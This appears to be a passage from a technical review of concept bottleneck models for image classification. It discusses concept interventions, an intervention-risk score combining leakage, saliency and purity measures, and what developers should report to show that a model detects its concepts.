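Successful interventions, however, do not show that a model detects its concepts, because an intervention overwrites the score regardless of where it came from. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to predict species without any concept loss, setting 22 of its neurons to the true concept values during training. Setting those neurons to the true values after training improved the network's predictions, although their own activations separated present from absent concepts with an AUC of only 81 percent.

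The usual experiments on CUB may also make interventions look more useful than they would be in practice. They supply class-level values, including the colors of hidden parts, which often differ from what a person would report from the photograph.

### The intervention-risk score

Alshami and colleagues combine three measurements into one estimate of how unreliable interventions are likely to be:

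risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

EPG is the share of a saliency map's positive weight that falls on the named part. CTL, which they take from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, is the average over concepts of

max(0, [I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)] / H(Y))

This is task leakage as a share of H(Y), the total uncertainty about the label.

Purity measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept better than all others. The agreement between true concept i and predicted concept j is

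A_ij = 1 / (1 + H(C_i | Ĉ_j) + H(Ĉ_j | C_i))

where the two H terms are the uncertainty that remains about each when the other is known. Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement for a true concept, averaged over concepts.

Alshami and colleagues call the sum a heuristic. They weight the terms equally because each lies between 0 and 1, and suggest that developers with other priorities set different weights in advance. The weights can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A has a CTL of 0.05, an EPG of 0.30 and a purity of 0.50, and model B has 0.20, 0.60 and 0.40. With equal weights, their risks are 1.25 and 1.20, so B looks slightly safer. If leakage (CTL) counts double, the risks are 1.30 and 1.40, so A looks safer.

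The three terms also have different ranges in practice. For yes-or-no concepts, with uncertainty in bits, the agreement between two concepts is never below 1/3, so even a perfect predictor's purity is at most 2/3. EPG depends on the saliency method. Switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM lowers the standard CBM's risk on CUB by 0.37, while the six models' EPG values under Grad-CAM differ by at most 0.14.

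A more serious problem arises on CUB. A network that always identified the species correctly and looked up its concepts from the species would have a CTL of 0 and the highest purity the class-level labels allow. Only the EPG term could show that the network does not detect the concepts. Alshami and colleagues compared the risk score with the models' accuracy, but not with the results of interventions. They leave broader studies of how people intervene to future work.

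### Have researchers tested grounding and interventions together?

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* comes closest to testing whether models that rely less on the background gain more from corrected concepts. It compares a standard CBM, a CEM and its own design, LDCBM, on CUB, AwA2 and the face dataset CelebA. One test removes the background from the images, and another replaces predicted concepts with correct or incorrect values. Without the background, the standard CBM lost the largest share of its concept accuracy on all three datasets (6.1 percent on CUB), and LDCBM lost the smallest (5.5 percent on CUB). But correct values helped the standard CBM at least as much as LDCBM, while the CEM gained less on CUB. In this small comparison, models that relied less on the background did not gain more from corrections.

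The paper describes its findings as associations and bases them on single training runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested both where the evidence was located and interventions for SL-CBM, but they used different datasets, comparing its maps with outlined attributes on RIVAL-10 and reporting the interventions on CUB.

No study appears to have varied only how well concept scores are grounded and then measured the effect on interventions. Yan and colleagues' models would suit such an experiment, because training them with and without the perturbation loss produces versions that are about equally accurate but differ greatly in how much their scores depend on the named part. People could examine the photographs and correct concepts in both versions.

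### What should a developer report?

The evidence should match the claim. Developers should report this evidence separately for each concept, because an average can hide that a model detects heads but infers tails from other parts of the image.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| The concept is probably present | How often positive and negative predictions are correct, using per-image labels for images like those users will have |
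| The score depends on the named part | The drop in the score when the part is hidden, compared with hiding a similar area of the same object |
| The score depends on the named property | How often the model reports a new attribute and stops reporting the old one when only that attribute changes, with unedited images from the same source as a control |
| The label depends on the concept score | How the label changes when only that score changes, and how much of the model's accuracy the scores alone can reproduce |
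| Corrections improve the label | Changes in label accuracy when people enter what they see in the photograph, including when they make mistakes |

Saralajew and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the concept labels alone predict the class, as a reference point for the model's accuracy. Saliency maps can help find suspicious concepts, but they cannot replace the tests that hide a part or change an attribute.

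To claim that a model detects a concept, a developer needs evidence for presence, for the part and for the property. Even then, the results describe only what the model usually does. For an important decision about a single photograph, the user should also hide or recolor the part in that photograph and check whether the score changes. A developer who has measured only concept accuracy should say that the model predicts the concept but may do so without detecting it.
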